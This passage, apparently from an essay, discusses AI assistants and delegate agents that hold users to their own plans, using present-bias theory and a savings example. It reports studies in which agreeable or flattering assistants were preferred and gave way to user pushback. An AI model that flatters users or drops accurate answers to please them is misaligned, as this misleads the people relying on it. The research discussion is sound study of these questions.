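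Even people who want such help may not look for it. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. One version occasionally asked users, as they scrolled, what they wanted to see more or less of, and then adjusted the feed. In the other, users had to open the settings and start the adjustment themselves.

Users of the first version refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times, compared with 0.14 times in the second group, or about one refinement for every seven people. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49 percent of the feed in the first group and 20 percent in the second. Both groups found the extension about equally easy to use, so the questions don't seem to have annoyed people much. Some people in the second group forgot that the extension existed.

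Companies have mixed reasons to offer such feeds, because less engagement-driven ranking can reduce the time people spend on a platform but doesn't always. According to *Bonsai* (2025), Meta's 2020 tests of feeds closer to chronological order cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), re-ranking feeds to reduce polarisation lowered the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but raised it on X.

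### Assistants that disagree

An assistant that protects a user's plans must sometimes tell her something unwelcome. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), respondents requested truthfulness more often than any other quality (49 percent). The trait they most often rejected was influencing users' opinions (18 percent), a category that included bias. Ana could take a reminder about her savings goal as either truthfulness or an attempt to influence her.

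In practice, people are less enthusiastic about an assistant that puts accuracy first. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the same model, each with different instructions. One was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistant, and in another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

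Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly, so the accuracy-first version gave them no measurable benefit on that task. But in separate tests where a simulated user kept challenging its answers, it was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the version without special instructions and 9 percent for the most agreeable one.

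People still prefer agreement when they can compare assistants. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one. About 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave the most useful advice. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) found in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* that 1,000 participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions.

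Outright refusals may be even less popular than disagreement. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the two frustrations users most often described with chat assistants were made-up information and censorship. Those users had not asked for restrictions, though, and Ana may feel differently about a refusal she requested.

In all these experiments, people disagreed with the assistant about facts, opinions or the quality of their work. An assistant that reminds Ana of her savings goal is supporting something she said earlier, which may feel less like criticism. None of the researchers tested that kind of reminder.

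Ratings given during or just after a conversation may also be a poor guide to what people want in the long run. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked disempowering them. The paper suggests that users may approve at the time of something they would later regret, or that they may have a lasting wish to let somebody else decide. The first explanation would be a reason to discount the ratings, and the second a reason to respect them. Asking the same users again a month later would help to tell which is right.

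### How the answer depends on when people are asked

Under the β–δ formula, one person can give opposite answers without any change in her tastes. Suppose a researcher asks Ana, whose β is 0.91 and δ is 1, whether she wants an agent that will wait for the $108 and refuse to give her the $100. Without the agent, she will take the $100.

- A month ahead, the agent's help is worth 0.91 × 8, or $7.28, to her, so she says yes.
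- On the day, she values the $108 at $98.28. She says no and would pay up to $1.72 to get out of the arrangement.

A hundred people like Ana would all support such an agent if surveyed a month ahead, but none would if surveyed on the day. People rarely answer surveys while they are being tempted, so surveys probably overstate how much they will like being restrained when the time comes. If Ana is naive, the error goes the other way, because a month ahead she will say that she doesn't need the agent.

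In Khambatta and colleagues' trial, the choice of article reflected what appealed to people at the time, while the question about time well spent asked them to look back. Barua and colleagues' results are consistent with present bias, even though people stated their longer-term wishes while scrolling, because the extension asked mostly about videos they would see later. β cancels out of a choice between two future videos, so even a present-biased user could give the planner's answer.

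*SwitchTube* (2026) describes a tool that limits phone or social media use as a way for the present self (the planner) to delegate a goal because it doesn't trust the future self (the doer) to keep to it. Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, as users expect, but they also frustrate people, who often abandon them.

Some users loosen their limits instead of abandoning them. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) cites the study *Not Now, Ask Later*. According to that study's subtitle, users weaken their behaviour-change plans over time but expect to strengthen them again soon, as people who are naive about their own self-control would.

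A trial of an AI delegate could follow the same people through all these moments. When setting up a savings agent, participants would choose whether it should remind them of their plan, make them wait a day or refuse withdrawals until a set date. The researchers would then assign strictness at random, to compare people who got what they had asked for with people who didn't. Participants would report how they felt about the agent when they tried to withdraw money, and again a month later. If people who had asked for refusals resented them on the day but were glad of them a month later, that would be good evidence that they wanted to be held to their plans.

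### When a user changes her mind

There is a strong case for letting Ana cancel her plan. Her situation or goals may have changed since she made it. For example, she may have learned that her rent is going up, or she may no longer want to buy a flat. She will also live with the result, and she usually knows more about her circumstances than the agent does. The care-planning participants expected their wishes to change with age and family responsibilities, and an agent that ignored such changes would be acting on wishes the person no longer had.

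But Ana may have asked in advance to be held to the plan. If she told the agent in January to refuse her requests until March, then an agent that gives way in February has also disobeyed her, and its help is worthless because she wanted protection from exactly this kind of request. Refusing her isn't paternalism in the usual sense, since the agent is following her judgement about what is good for her, not its own. Her consent covers only what she foresaw, though. If she was thinking of concert tickets when she gave the instruction, she did not agree to go without money for an urgent dental bill.

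An agent could often learn something by asking about the future as well as the present. If Ana wants to stop next month's transfer into savings as well as today's, present bias is an unlikely reason, because both spending and saving next month's money are still a month away. The agent can cancel that later transfer with little risk of giving in to an impulse. If she wants to skip only today's transfer and promises to resume next month, the agent can't tell from her answer whether she has an emergency or is tempted to spend.
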